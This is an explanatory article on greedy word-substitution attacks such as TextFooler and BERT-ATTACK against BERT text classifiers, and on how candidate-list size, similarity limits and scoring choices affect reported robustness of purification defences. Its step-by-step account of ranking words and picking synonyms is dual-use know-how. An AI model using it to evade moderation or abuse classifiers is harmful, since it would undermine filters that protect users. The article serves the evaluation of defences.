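# Measuring defences against greedy word-substitution attacks: how the attack and its budget shape apparent robustness

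## How greedy word-substitution attacks work and how robustness is scored

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into fixed classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or news topics. Websites use classifiers to rank reviews and catch abusive comments. Since the late 2010s, researchers have repeatedly shown that a few small edits to a text can change a classifier's answer even when most human readers would judge the text as before. The edited text is called an adversarial example. A word-substitution attack searches for adversarial examples by replacing words with near-synonyms. The attacks in common use are greedy, meaning that they rank the words of a text by importance, then replace them one at a time, keeping at each step the replacement that most reduces the classifier's confidence in its original answer.

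Commercial systems have proved vulnerable too. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) used a mix of near-synonyms and deliberate typos to attack the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft, and reported a 100% success rate on film reviews. Such results prompted many papers on defences, which change how a classifier is trained or how it handles its input. To score a defence, researchers attack it and count the test texts that it still classifies correctly. That count depends on the defence, but also on how many replacement words the attack may try, how it searches among them, how often it may query the classifier and how much information each query returns.

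These tests often use two datasets, AG News and IMDB. AG News holds the titles and descriptions of news articles in four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology), with 120,000 texts for training and 7,600 for testing. The texts are short, with reported averages of 40 to 44 words. IMDB holds 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, half of them for testing, with reported averages of 208 to 220 words. The attacks usually target BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its common version has 110 million parameters, which is small by present standards. Researchers fine-tune the pre-trained model, which means they continue its training on labelled texts for one task.

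### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which is now regularly used to test defences. The attacker knows nothing about the classifier's architecture, parameters or training data, but can submit texts and receive the predicted class and the probability of every class for each one. TextFooler is therefore a score-based attack. A hard-label attack, which receives only the predicted class, could not use the same procedure because the first step requires the probabilities.

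In that step the attack deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier with what remains. The importance of a word is the fall in the probability of the true class:

importance of word *i* = P(true class, full text) − P(true class, text without word *i*)

If deleting a word is enough to change the predicted class, the formula also adds the rise in the new class's probability. The attack then ranks the words from most to least important and removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from this list, because replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical.

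Next, the attack uses word embeddings to find replacements for the word at the top of the list. Embeddings represent every word in the vocabulary as a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists shows how closely related the two words are. Ordinary embeddings can place "better" right beside "worst" because the two words appear in similar sentences, as Li and colleagues noticed while building TextBugger. TextFooler therefore uses embeddings that other researchers had adjusted specifically for finding synonyms. It takes the word's nearest neighbours in these embeddings, up to a fixed number called the candidate count, K, which Jin and colleagues set at 50.

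The attack then filters the list of candidates twice. It first drops any candidate with a different part of speech from the original word. It then puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, to compare the sentence before and after the substitution. If the two lists of numbers differ too much, the attack drops the candidate.

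The attack then runs the classifier on each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the predicted class, the attack succeeds and stops, keeping the one whose text is most similar to the original. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most reduces the probability of the true class, if any reduces it, and moves on to the next word in the ranking. It never changes earlier replacements. If it reaches the end of the ranking without changing the predicted class, the attack fails and the text counts in the classifier's favour.

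The attack seldom fails against an undefended BERT. When Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG News, with 22% of the words changed, and from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB, with 6.1% changed.

Other greedy attacks rank words and choose substitutes differently. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) masks each word instead of deleting it as TextFooler does, and measures importance by the fall in the true class's logit (the raw score before conversion into a probability). Its candidates are BERT's K likeliest words for that position, which depend on the surrounding sentence. When TextBugger has access only to the classifier's outputs, it ranks the sentences of a text first and then the words inside them. For each word, it chooses among four kinds of typo and a swap with one of the word's five nearest neighbours. Testers who care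 only about word substitution can switch the typos off, as Raman, Maini and colleagues did in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023). PWWS, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), draws its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. It orders words by a combination of their importance and the damage that their best synonym does, so it has to try the synonyms of every word before setting the order. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still used the WordNet variant, with an explanation tool to pick which words to replace.

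### A five-word review

Take the review "Truly dull film, badly acted", whose true class is negative, and a classifier that gives "negative" a probability of 0.96. All the probabilities here are invented. Five deletions produce the ranking:

| Word deleted | P(negative) without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| badly | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| acted | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| truly | 0.94 | 0.02 |
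| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |

With K = 4, the nearest neighbours of "dull" are "boring", "drab", "bore" and "muted", in that order. The part-of-speech filter drops "bore" because it is not an adjective. The classifier gives "negative" a score of 0.97 with "boring", 0.80 with "drab" and 0.62 with "muted". None of these substitutions changes the classifier's answer, so the attack keeps "muted", which gave the lowest score, and moves on to "badly".

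The neighbours of "badly" are "poorly", "wrongly", "sorely" and "severely". Suppose that "wrongly" fails the sentence comparison. With "muted" already in the text, the probability of "negative" is 0.56 for "poorly", 0.47 for "sorely" and 0.41 for "severely". The last two both change the class to positive. "Severely" lowers the probability further, but among substitutes that change the class, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, which here is "sorely". The attack stops with "Truly muted film, sorely acted" after twelve queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and six for the substitutions.

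### What the attack may try and what it does try

The allowed set consists of all the altered texts that the attack's rules permit. It is easy to confuse with search effort, which is how much of that set the attack examines.

For a text of L words with K candidates each, every position can hold the original word or one of K others, which gives up to (K + 1)ᴸ possible texts. The greedy attack spends about L queries on the ranking and at most K × L on substitutions. For a text of 44 words, the average length of an AG News item in one count, the figures are:

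| | K = 12 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, L + K × L | 572 | 2,244 |
| Possible texts, (K + 1)ᴸ | about 10⁴⁹ | about 10⁷⁵ |

Both rows are upper limits. Stop words and filters shrink the set of allowed texts and save queries, because a candidate that fails a filter never reaches the classifier. Early stopping saves many more queries. Against BERT on AG News, Jin and colleagues' attack needed 357 queries on average with K = 50, about a sixth of the upper limit. A tester can also impose a modification cap, the largest share of words that the attack may change. A cap of 30% allows thirteen changes in 44 words and cuts the number of possible texts at K = 50 from 10⁷⁵ to roughly 6 × 10³², of which the attack still examines only a tiny fraction.

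Jin and colleagues ran two side experiments, each changing one part of the attack. Both used BERT on one-sentence film reviews, where the full attack left an accuracy of 11.5%. When they removed the sentence comparison, which enlarged the allowed set, accuracy fell to 6.2%. When they restored it and replaced the importance ranking with a random choice of words, keeping the share of changed words the same, accuracy rose to 68.3%. On AG News, the random choice left an accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 12.5% for the ranked attack. The classifier was unchanged, so a tester who used only the random version would have overestimated the robustness of an undefended BERT.

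Implementations of the same attack can also have different allowed sets. The paper gives 0.7 as the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, whereas TextAttack, an open-source library often used in later evaluations of defences, sets 0.5 because its developers found that value in the released code. That code also omitted a division by π when it converted the angle between two sentences into a similarity, so a threshold of 0.5 in the original code corresponds to 0.84 on TextAttack's scale. The paper's prose describes comparing each altered text with the original text, but its pseudocode and TextAttack compare it with the version just before it, so small shifts in meaning can add up over a series of replacements.

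### Why the surviving accuracy is an upper bound

A user of a defence would like to know its worst-case accuracy, which is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted alteration.

If a greedy attack finds an alteration that changes the model's answer, the text also counts as a failure in the worst case, since one such alteration is enough. If the attack finds none, there may be none, or it may have missed one. Every text that survives because the attack missed an alteration inflates the score. Accuracy under attack is therefore always at least as high as worst-case accuracy on the same texts, but we can't tell how much higher from the result alone.

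If K is cut to 2 for the same five-word review, "muted" is no longer on the list. The attack rejects "boring", which raises the probability of "negative", and keeps "drab", which gives a probability of 0.80. If "poorly" then lowers it to 0.66 and the candidates for the remaining words lower it to 0.55, the attack fails and the review counts as correctly classified. But the classifier might have given "Truly boring film, poorly performed" only 0.45. Although each of those words was on the list, the attack never submitted the combination because it had rejected "boring" at the first step, when it tested the word by itself.

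In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of eleven defences, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) caution more generally that defences supported only by experiments carry no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. Certified accuracy counts only texts with a proof that no alteration in a stated allowed set changes the model's correct answer, so it is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy over that set.

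All this complicates any comparison between two values of K. A word's fifty nearest neighbours include its twelve nearest, so when K rises from 12 to 50, the new allowed set contains the old one and worst-case accuracy cannot rise. The search also changes. The greedy attack may make about four times as many queries, but the allowed set grows by a factor of 10²⁶, so the attack examines a far smaller share of it.

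If accuracy under attack then drops, there are two possible explanations. The classifier may have been right about every text in the smaller set, so that only the added words can fool it. Or the smaller set may already have contained texts that fool it, but the greedy search missed them and the extra words made a successful attack easier to find. Telling these apart requires holding K fixed and searching harder, with a non-greedy algorithm or a larger query budget. On a single text, the greedy attack can do worse with more candidates if a new word looks best at one step but does not lead to a successful attack. Over a thousand texts, the overall drop in accuracy hides these cases.

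### Four measures that can disagree

Let *n* be the number of test texts, *c* the number the classifier gets right before any attack, and *s* the number of those *c* texts for which the attack changes the classifier's answer. The attack skips texts the classifier already gets wrong.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | *c* / *n* |
| Accuracy under attack | (*c* − *s*) / *n* |
| Attack success rate | *s* / *c* |
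| Average queries | total queries on the attacked texts / *c* |

Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. For instance, Jin and colleagues reduced an older type of network's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 96.0% to 2.1%, and 1 − 2.1/96.0 gives the 97.8% success rate they report. Published results do not always fit this equation exactly. In the 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but the other three quantities on 1,000 texts drawn from it, so recomputed success rates often differ from the reported ones by a few tenths of a percentage point, and occasionally by more.

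A good defence should have high accuracy under attack and a low attack success rate. The two measures can favour different defences, because the success rate is the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes, which excludes texts the classifier got wrong before the attack. In the extreme case, a program that answers "positive" to every review has an attack success rate of zero, but on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad reviews, its accuracy is 50% both before and after the attack.

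*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) proposes a defence that masks parts of a text and lets a language model fill them in before classification. One of the paper's tables compares this defence with ASCC, which trains the classifier on mixtures of each word's listed synonyms. The comparison uses the IMDB dataset and a genetic attack, which breeds altered texts over several generations.

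| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCC | 77.0% | 71.0% | 7.8% |
| Purification | 93.0% | 79.0% | 15.1% |

The attack success rate is the accuracy lost under attack divided by clean accuracy, which gives 6.0/77.0 for ASCC and 14.0/93.0 for purification. The attack therefore succeeds about half as often against ASCC, although purification's accuracy under attack is eight points higher. Accuracy under attack is the better guide for a user who wants correct answers, because it also counts as errors the reviews that the classifier misread before any attack. The success rate measures only how often the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one. It is worth reporting, but only beside clean accuracy. The 77.0% also needs care, because the 2021 benchmark gives ASCC a clean accuracy of 87.8% on the same dataset. A defence's accuracy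 on unaltered text evidently depends a good deal on who implements it and how.

The average number of queries per text can also rank defences differently from accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues treat a high number as a merit, since the attack then takes more effort. In their TextFooler test on AG News, the attacker needed an average of 583 queries per text against RanMASK, which classifies many randomly masked copies of a text and pools the results, and 419 against FreeLB++, a form of training on perturbed word embeddings. Yet RanMASK kept an accuracy of only 37.9%, compared with 51.5% for FreeLB++. The extra queries matter if the classifier's owner charges for them or limits them, but an attacker with unlimited free access would do better against RanMASK.

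### How many texts stand behind a percentage

Attacks are slow because each text can take hundreds or thousands of queries, so testers attack a sample. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* randomly chosen texts, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Near 50% accuracy, this is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 texts and about 10 for 100. The margin shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, and at 10% accuracy it is about 2 points for 1,000 texts. It covers only the random error from sampling texts, not the alterations that the attack failed to find, so a larger sample would not close the gap between accuracy under attack and worst-case accuracy.

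Main results are usually based on samples of 1,000 texts, but side experiments often use fewer. Li and colleagues used 1,000 texts for their main results on purification and 100 for the rest, because attacks become very slow against a model that resists them. If the comparison with ASCC used 100 texts, as its round percentages suggest, the margins of error are about 9 points for the 71.0% and 8 for the 79.0%, and the two success rates represent 6 texts out of 77 and 14 out of 93. With so few texts, neither ranking is secure, so the example shows that the two measures can conflict but is weak evidence about which defence is better.

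When two defences are tested on the same texts, part of the sampling error cancels, because a text that is easy to attack under one defence is often easy to attack under the other. With separate samples of 1,000 texts, the margin of error for the difference between two accuracies near 50% would be over 4 points. Training also adds variation, because the same recipe produces a slightly different classifier each time. Raman and colleagues trained each model three times and attacked a fixed set of 1,000 texts. Their defence, which has the model fill in a blank in a prompt and takes the class from the word it chooses, kept 51.5% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, with a spread of 2.1 points. Ordinary fine-tuning kept 42.9%, with a spread of 0.7 points. Because the texts were fixed, these spreads reflect only the training runs and don't include the 3-point margin for the choice of texts.

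## A purification defence tested with 12 and with 50 candidate words

The purification defence compared with ASCC above shows how much K can change a result. Its developers ran the same attacks with different values of K, and on IMDB the defended classifier kept 81.5% accuracy under TextFooler at K = 12 and 51.0% at K = 50. *Rebuild and Ensemble* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) first described the method, and Li and colleagues published it under its present title in 2023.

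The idea comes from image classification, where a defender adds random noise to a picture that an attacker may have altered, then has a generative model remove the noise, hoping to remove the attacker's changes with it. A word can't be made slightly noisy, so the text version uses masks as noise. Li and colleagues also wanted a defence that works without the attacker's synonym list, which several earlier methods train on but a real defender would be unlikely to have.

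### Masking, refilling and averaging

BERT learns during pre-training to predict masked words from their surroundings, and ordinary fine-tuning makes no effort to preserve this skill. Li and colleagues preserve it, so that one model can both repair a text and classify it. When a text arrives, the defence makes ten copies. In each copy it masks some words at random and inserts extra masks at random places, and the model then fills every mask with a word that fits. Finally, the model classifies the ten refilled copies and averages the results:

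P(class) = (1/10) × [P(class, refilled copy 1) + … + P(class, refilled copy 10)]

The attacker sees only this average. If a mask covers one of the attacker's substitutes, the model will probably replace it with a less harmful word. But the defence does not identify suspect words before masking, so any single copy still contains most of the substitutes.

One of the paper's examples is a film review whose writer claims to have the "good common logical sense to know that oil can not last forever". BERT-ATTACK fooled an undefended BERT by changing a few words, such as "revolves" to "spins". Against the defended model, it replaced far more words, producing "wonderful general sense to knows that oils can not last endless", but the average probability of the correct class was still 80.1%. One refilled copy recovered "common" and "forever" but kept "wonderful", "knows" and "oils". The defence failed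 on a second review. Four of its refilled copies gave the correct class probabilities of 75.0%, 57.1%, 39.6% and 22.0%, and the overall average was 49.4%, just low enough to change the answer.

The model learns both tasks together. It receives a text with 15% of its word pieces masked, and has to classify the text and recover the original words. The training procedure then computes which shifts in the word embeddings would increase the model's errors most, applies them, and trains the model to recover the original words again, including those that weren't masked. The shifted embeddings stand in for the synonyms that the defender doesn't know. Li and colleagues allow shifts of up to 0.2, compared with the 0.01 they give for FreeLB and TAVAT, two earlier methods that also train on shifted embeddings. The large shifts are meant to damage some words badly, so that the model learns to repair them.

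### Accuracy at 12 candidates and at about 50

In the main tests, the attacks queried the complete defended system, so they could base each substitution on the system's averaged scores. Besides K = 12 candidate words, Li and colleagues tested the attacks' usual settings of 50 for TextFooler and 48 for BERT-ATTACK. The gain is the defended accuracy minus the undefended accuracy, in percentage points.

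| Dataset and attack | K | Undefended BERT | Defended BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 12 | 20.4% | 81.5% | 61.1 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 50 | 2.8% | 51.0% | 48.2 |
| IMDB, BERT-ATTACK | 12 | 18.5% | 76.7% | 58.2 |
| IMDB, BERT-ATTACK | 48 | 3.2% | 44.5% | 41.3 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 12 | 32.8% | 61.5% | 28.7 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 50 | 19.4% | 34.9% | 15.5 |
| AG News, BERT-ATTACK | 12 | 34.3% | 49.7% | 15.4 |
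| AG News, BERT-ATTACK | 48 | 14.1% | 22.5% | 8.4 |

The defence helps in every row, but the gain shrinks every time K rises, by about a fifth to a third on IMDB and by nearly half on AG News. The gain is an imperfect measure because, at K = 12 on IMDB, undefended BERT could lose only another 20.4 points, whereas the defended model could lose 81.5. Dividing the gain by the accuracy that undefended BERT loses to the attack gives the share of the damage that the defence repairs. Under TextFooler, this share falls from 83% to 53% on IMDB and from 48% to 21% on AG News. The ratio of defended to undefended accuracy rises from 4 to 18 on IMDB, but only because undefended accuracy falls to 2.8%.

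Li and colleagues write in their introduction that the defence brings accuracy to "only a few percent lower than the original accuracy when the candidates are limited". With 12 candidate words (K = 12), the smallest loss in the main results is 11.5 points, from 93.0% to 81.5% on IMDB. On AG News, the defended BERT starts at 90.6% and loses 29.1 points under TextFooler and 40.9 under BERT-ATTACK. The quoted claim may refer to even fewer candidates. The paper also tries K = 6, at which undefended BERT already fails while the defended model holds up. This counts in the defence's favour, since it shows that an attack with a short candidate list is still a serious threat to an ordinary classifier.

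The paper also says that rival defences end up below random guessing. This is true on IMDB, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, but not on AG News at K = 12, where the rivals keep 34% to 40% and guessing among the four topics gives 25%. The defended BERT itself drops below 25% on AG News when BERT-ATTACK has 48 candidates.

The defence did worse on AG News than on IMDB, but we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the texts and how much from the attack rules. AG News texts are much shorter, so each substitution affects a larger share of the text. Li and colleagues also set a lower minimum sentence similarity for AG News (0.5, compared with 0.7 for IMDB), so attacks on it could produce texts less similar to the originals.

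Li and colleagues suspect that accuracy falls when K rises because long candidate lists contain words that damage the meaning. If so, some of the texts lost to the attack would not be fair tests. The fall could also occur because a larger K makes the search easier, and they did not run a more thorough search at a fixed K to rule this out.

### The rival defences in the same table

With 12 candidate words (K = 12), purification is compared only with two relatively weak defences, TAVAT and Adv-HotFlip, which trains on word swaps chosen using the model's gradients. Under TextFooler, the better of the two kept 36.1% accuracy on IMDB and 40.1% on AG News. The stronger defences, FreeLB++ and RanMASK, have results only on IMDB, and none at K = 12.

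In the table's IMDB results with the longer candidate lists, FreeLB++ has an accuracy of 45.3% under TextFooler and 39.9% under BERT-ATTACK, with a clean accuracy of 93.2%. Purification leads by 5.7 and 4.6 points respectively under the two attacks. All three FreeLB++ figures match those in the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, which shares two authors with *Rebuild and Ensemble*, so they were almost certainly taken from that benchmark and not measured again.

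On IMDB, the benchmark's attacks could change at most 10% of the words and had to keep sentence similarity at 0.84 or higher. The purification paper mentions no cap on changed words, and its similarity limit of 0.7 is ambiguous because Li and colleagues used both TextAttack and the attacks' original code, which measure similarity on different scales. On the original code's scale, 0.7 corresponds to about 0.90 in TextAttack, which is stricter than the benchmark's limit. On TextAttack's own scale, 0.7 is looser. As a rough check, undefended BERT scored 10.3% under TextFooler in the benchmark and 2.8% in the purification paper, which suggests that the benchmark's attack was milder. If so, FreeLB++ would have scored below 45.3% under the purification paper's attack, and purification's lead on IMDB is probably larger than the table shows.

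On AG News, the missing rows would have been less favourable to purification. The benchmark's TextFooler results quoted earlier also come from 50 candidates, and both FreeLB++ (51.5%) and RanMASK (37.9%) scored higher than purification (34.9%). However, the benchmark capped changes at 30% of the words. Undefended BERT scored almost the same in the two papers (19.1% and 19.4%), but a cap matters most for a robust model, because the attack has to change more words to fool it. The cap may therefore account for part of FreeLB++'s 16.6-point lead. A fair ranking would need all three defences to be tested under the same attack, and the claim that purification beats the best earlier methods is based on IMDB alone.

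Two other rows need careful reading. The purification paper's RanMASK result uses RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with longer pre-training, and has 26.8% accuracy on IMDB under BERT-ATTACK, whereas the benchmark's BERT version has 36.0%. Undefended RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler falls only from 26.3% at K = 12 to 25.2% at K = 50, while every other model tested at both settings loses more than ten points. The paper doesn't comment on this difference. If the 25.2% is a mistake, the defence's 29.1-point gain for RoBERTa at K = 50 is wrong too.

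### Which parts of the defence matter

Li and colleagues also switched parts of the defence off, using 100 IMDB reviews and K = 12. Six of their ten variants are enough to show the pattern:

| Training | Copies | Masks refilled? | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | several | yes | 86% | 77% |
| Joint | one | yes | 63% | 52% |
| Ordinary | several | yes | 72% | 60% |
| Ordinary | several | no | 75% | 62% |
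| Ordinary | one | yes | 20% | 13% |
| Ordinary (no defence) | none | – | 20% | 18% |

Refilling masked words, the step purification is named after, does not improve robustness by itself. With ordinary training and a single copy, it leaves accuracy under TextFooler at 20%. Averaging over several randomly masked copies raises accuracy to 75%, even without refilling. Joint training with one refilled copy gives 63%. The complete defence reaches 86%, but with only 100 texts, the 11-point difference from 75% is about as large as the margin of error. Much of the robustness at K = 12 may therefore come from averaging over random copies. All these tests used K = 12, so we don't know which part of the defence fails at K = 50.

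Using several copies instead of one helps a great deal, but Li and colleagues found no further improvement from larger ensembles. They suspect that more copies smooth the scores and so help the attacker. This makes sense because the random masks make the same text's score vary between queries, and a greedy attack may mistake a chance change in the score for the effect of a word. In an appendix, they replaced the average with a vote among the copies, which hides most of the score information. Accuracy at K = 12 rose from 82% to 88%, again on 100 texts. This is the only result at K = 12 that comes close to "a few percent" below the clean accuracy of 93%.

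An attacker who knew about the random masks could submit each candidate several times and average the answers, and could also use a masked language model to find substitutes that are likely to survive refilling. Li and colleagues ran no such adaptive attacks. They tested the defence only with TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and the genetic attack, all designed for ordinary classifiers. Even the 51.0% at K = 50 is therefore little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who has studied it.

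### MaskPure and the effect of the output

Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, kept the mask-and-refill procedure but dropped the joint training. They used one BERT to classify and a second to fill the masks, and fine-tuned the second on texts from the same dataset. The defence masks 30% of the words in each of eleven copies. They tried three ways of combining the copies: averaging the scores, reporting each class's share of the votes, and reporting only the winner, which gets a score of 1 while the other classes get 0. The results for AG News under TextFooler, with 1,000 texts, can be set beside the earlier ones:

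| | K = 12 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, undefended | 32.8% | 19.4% |
| Li and colleagues, averaged scores | 61.5% | 34.9% |
| MaskPure, undefended | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| MaskPure, averaged scores | 63.9% | 53.5% |
| MaskPure, vote shares | 76.3% | 69.3% |
| MaskPure, winner only | 85.8% | 84.0% |

With averaged scores, the two defences are level at K = 12, but MaskPure is 18.6 points ahead at K = 50. Its gain over undefended BERT grows slightly, from 34.4 to 37.0 points, so a purification defence doesn't have to lose most of its benefit when the candidate list gets longer. Gietz and Kalita hypothesise that one model trained for two tasks has to compromise between them, but this doesn't explain why the compromise would weaken the defence so much at K = 50 and hardly at all at K = 12. The masking rate, the classifier and possibly the similarity limits also differed. A similarity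 limit, like a modification cap, matters most when the attack needs many changes.

Gietz and Kalita report an advantage of more than 25 points over Li and colleagues for K = 12. The difference on AG News is 24.3 points, and that figure comes from comparing MaskPure's winner-only output with an average. Compared like for like, the difference is 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

The IMDB results use 100 reviews. At K = 12, accuracy under attack was 73% with averaged scores and 82% with the winner-only version. Gietz and Kalita tested only the winner-only version at K = 50, where accuracy was 64%. On this dataset, the longer candidate list therefore lowered accuracy by 18 points even though the attacker could not see the scores. Undefended BERT, attacked by TextFooler at K = 12, scored 20.4% in the tests by Li and colleagues and 5.3% in those by Gietz and Kalita. The dataset,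 attack and K were nominally the same, so the classifiers or the remaining attack settings must have differed. MaskPure's table nevertheless copies the results for rival defences from the earlier paper and compares them with its own.

Gietz and Kalita also calculated certificates, which cover any replacement word and so do not depend on K. Their median certificate on AG News covers a change to one word when 30% of the words are masked and to two words when 60% are masked. By comparison, TextFooler changes about a fifth of the words in an AG News text to fool an ordinary BERT. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the calculation approximates one of the quantities in the proof.

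### Rewriting with larger language models

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) replaced mask-filling with ATINTER, a model trained to rewrite the whole of an attacked text so that it is harmless when it reaches the classifier. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, ATINTER improved accuracy under attack by more than four points over the best existing defence. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for that defence. A version trained only on SST-2 also improved robustness on AG News by more than 10%, which is useful for a defender who doesn't want to train a new rewriter for every task.

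Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Text Purification*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, without further training, to rewrite the attacked text. They followed the earlier work in using TextFooler with K = 12 and K = 50. For BERT, accuracy after rewriting was 79.3% and 73.5% on IMDB, and 83.6% and 81.3% on AG News. Raising K from 12 to 50 therefore lowered accuracy by only 5.8 and 2.3 percentage points. The K = 50 results are far above the 51.0% and 34.9% that Li and colleagues reported, but the test was much easier.

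Moraffah and colleagues first collected altered texts that fooled the undefended classifier and then had GPT-3.5 clean them. The attack never queried the defended system, so it stopped as soon as the undefended classifier made a mistake and could not search for changes that would survive rewriting. A larger K can make the texts easier to clean in such a test, because the attack may need fewer changes when it has more words to choose from. In one of their examples, the headline "Consumer Prices Down, Industry Output Up" becomes "Eaters Pricing Down, Departments Product Arriba" at K = 12 and the milder "User Charging Down, Industry Product Up" at K = 50.

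The main prompt also contains the correct class, which a defender would not know, and asks for a sentence that the classifier will assign to it. The prompt includes the mistaken class too, which on IMDB is enough to identify the correct one, since there are only two. On AG News at K = 50, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78% when Moraffah and colleagues removed the instruction to correct the label, and to 52.7% when they asked only for a paraphrase, without mentioning labels. They conclude from the 78% that the method works without the correct class. The 52.7% is the safer estimate of what a defender could expect, although it too was measured on altered texts aimed at a different system.

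A rewritten text can also be classified correctly even though it misstates the original. The original article reports that consumer prices fell as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. The cleaned version of the K = 50 text attributes the fall to "a significant increase in energy costs". The classifier correctly labels both as business, so the accuracy figure doesn't reflect the error.

### Purification in 2025 and 2026

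More recent work has moved away from comparing candidate counts. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses a language model to correct typos, lookalike characters and odd synonyms in a text, and to explain each correction. The explanations are not always reliable. In one sample, the model treats "gaol" as a disguised form of "goal" and calls the two words homophones, although "gaol" is an old British spelling of "jail". Correcting rare but legitimate words can damage texts that nobody has attacked.

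*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) removes principal components, the directions of greatest variation, from the model's internal representation and leaves the text unchanged. Its tests use TextAttack's default settings, which give TextFooler 50 candidates. These settings are easier to reproduce than those of Li and colleagues, but testing a single value of K can't show how quickly the protection weakens as K increases.

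*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), covers attacks and defences built on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps. Three of the defences are for text classifiers. The survey compares attacks by success rate, transfer to other models, query budget, fluency and ability to evade defences, but not by candidate count, which would have no meaning for some newer attacks. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026), for example, an automated agent rewrites entire claims and sees only a yes-or-no decision. This attack has no list of substitute words to shorten, so the accompanying defence, a form of purification, targets complicated sentences and hedging.

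## Whether the altered texts still mean the same

If long candidate lists contain words that damage the meaning, as Li and colleagues suspected, purification's lower accuracy at K = 50 is partly unfair. A robustness test counts every changed answer as a mistake, on the assumption that the correct answer stayed the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where it probably didn't. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its answer from positive to negative. Many readers would also call the altered text negative, but the test counts BERT's answer as a mistake.

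A word's fiftieth nearest neighbour is often not a synonym, so an attack that can substitute it will sometimes change the correct label as well as the classifier's prediction. Accuracy under attack then understates the classifier's robustness, and a tester might prefer the accuracy measured under a weaker attack, with K = 12 candidates per word. This argument holds only if such texts are common and a shorter candidate list prevents them.

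### How readers judge the altered texts

The most direct check is to ask people which class an altered text belongs to. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a survey of 378 adults, who judged the sentiment of texts from nine word-based attacks. They gave the correct class for 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. For four of the attacks, they got over 80% right, not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals. For each of the other five, they misclassified more than a quarter of the altered texts.

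Jin and colleagues' attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, so it turned correct answers into wrong ones on 77.3% of the texts. People in the survey misread 28% of altered texts, or about 19% after allowing for the originals they also misread. If the same shares held on IMDB and testers stopped counting the misread texts as failures, BERT's accuracy under attack would be roughly 28% to 35%. That is at least double the published figure, but still poor. The estimate is also on the high side, because an attacker who noticed that an altered text had changed its meaning could have looked for another.

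The share of altered texts that lose their original meaning varies with the attack. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), Meng and Wattenhofer tested their own word-substitution attack on human readers, using 100 altered texts from each dataset. On IMDB, the readers' accuracy was only 2% lower than on the originals.

Morris and colleagues set a stricter test by asking judges to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They thought earlier studies had got overly favourable results by asking how "similar" two texts were, since two long texts that differ by a few words look similar whatever those words are. They set the pass mark at an average of 4 ("Agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic attack 2.70.

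The genetic attack scored lower than TextFooler even though its word similarity requirement was stricter. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between the embeddings of a word and its replacement (1 means that they point the same way), while TextFooler required 0.5. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler did better because it also compares whole sentences. But TextFooler was used against BERT and the genetic attack against an older type of network, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the limits.

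In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers 100 single-word substitutions from each of four attacks, each in its immediate context. The workers rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. BAE, like BERT-ATTACK, takes its candidates from BERT's predictions.

| Attack | Source of candidates | K | Average rating | Rated above 5 ("Somewhat Agree") |
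|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | embeddings | 50 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | no limit | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | BERT | 48 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT | 50 | 1.85 | 3% |

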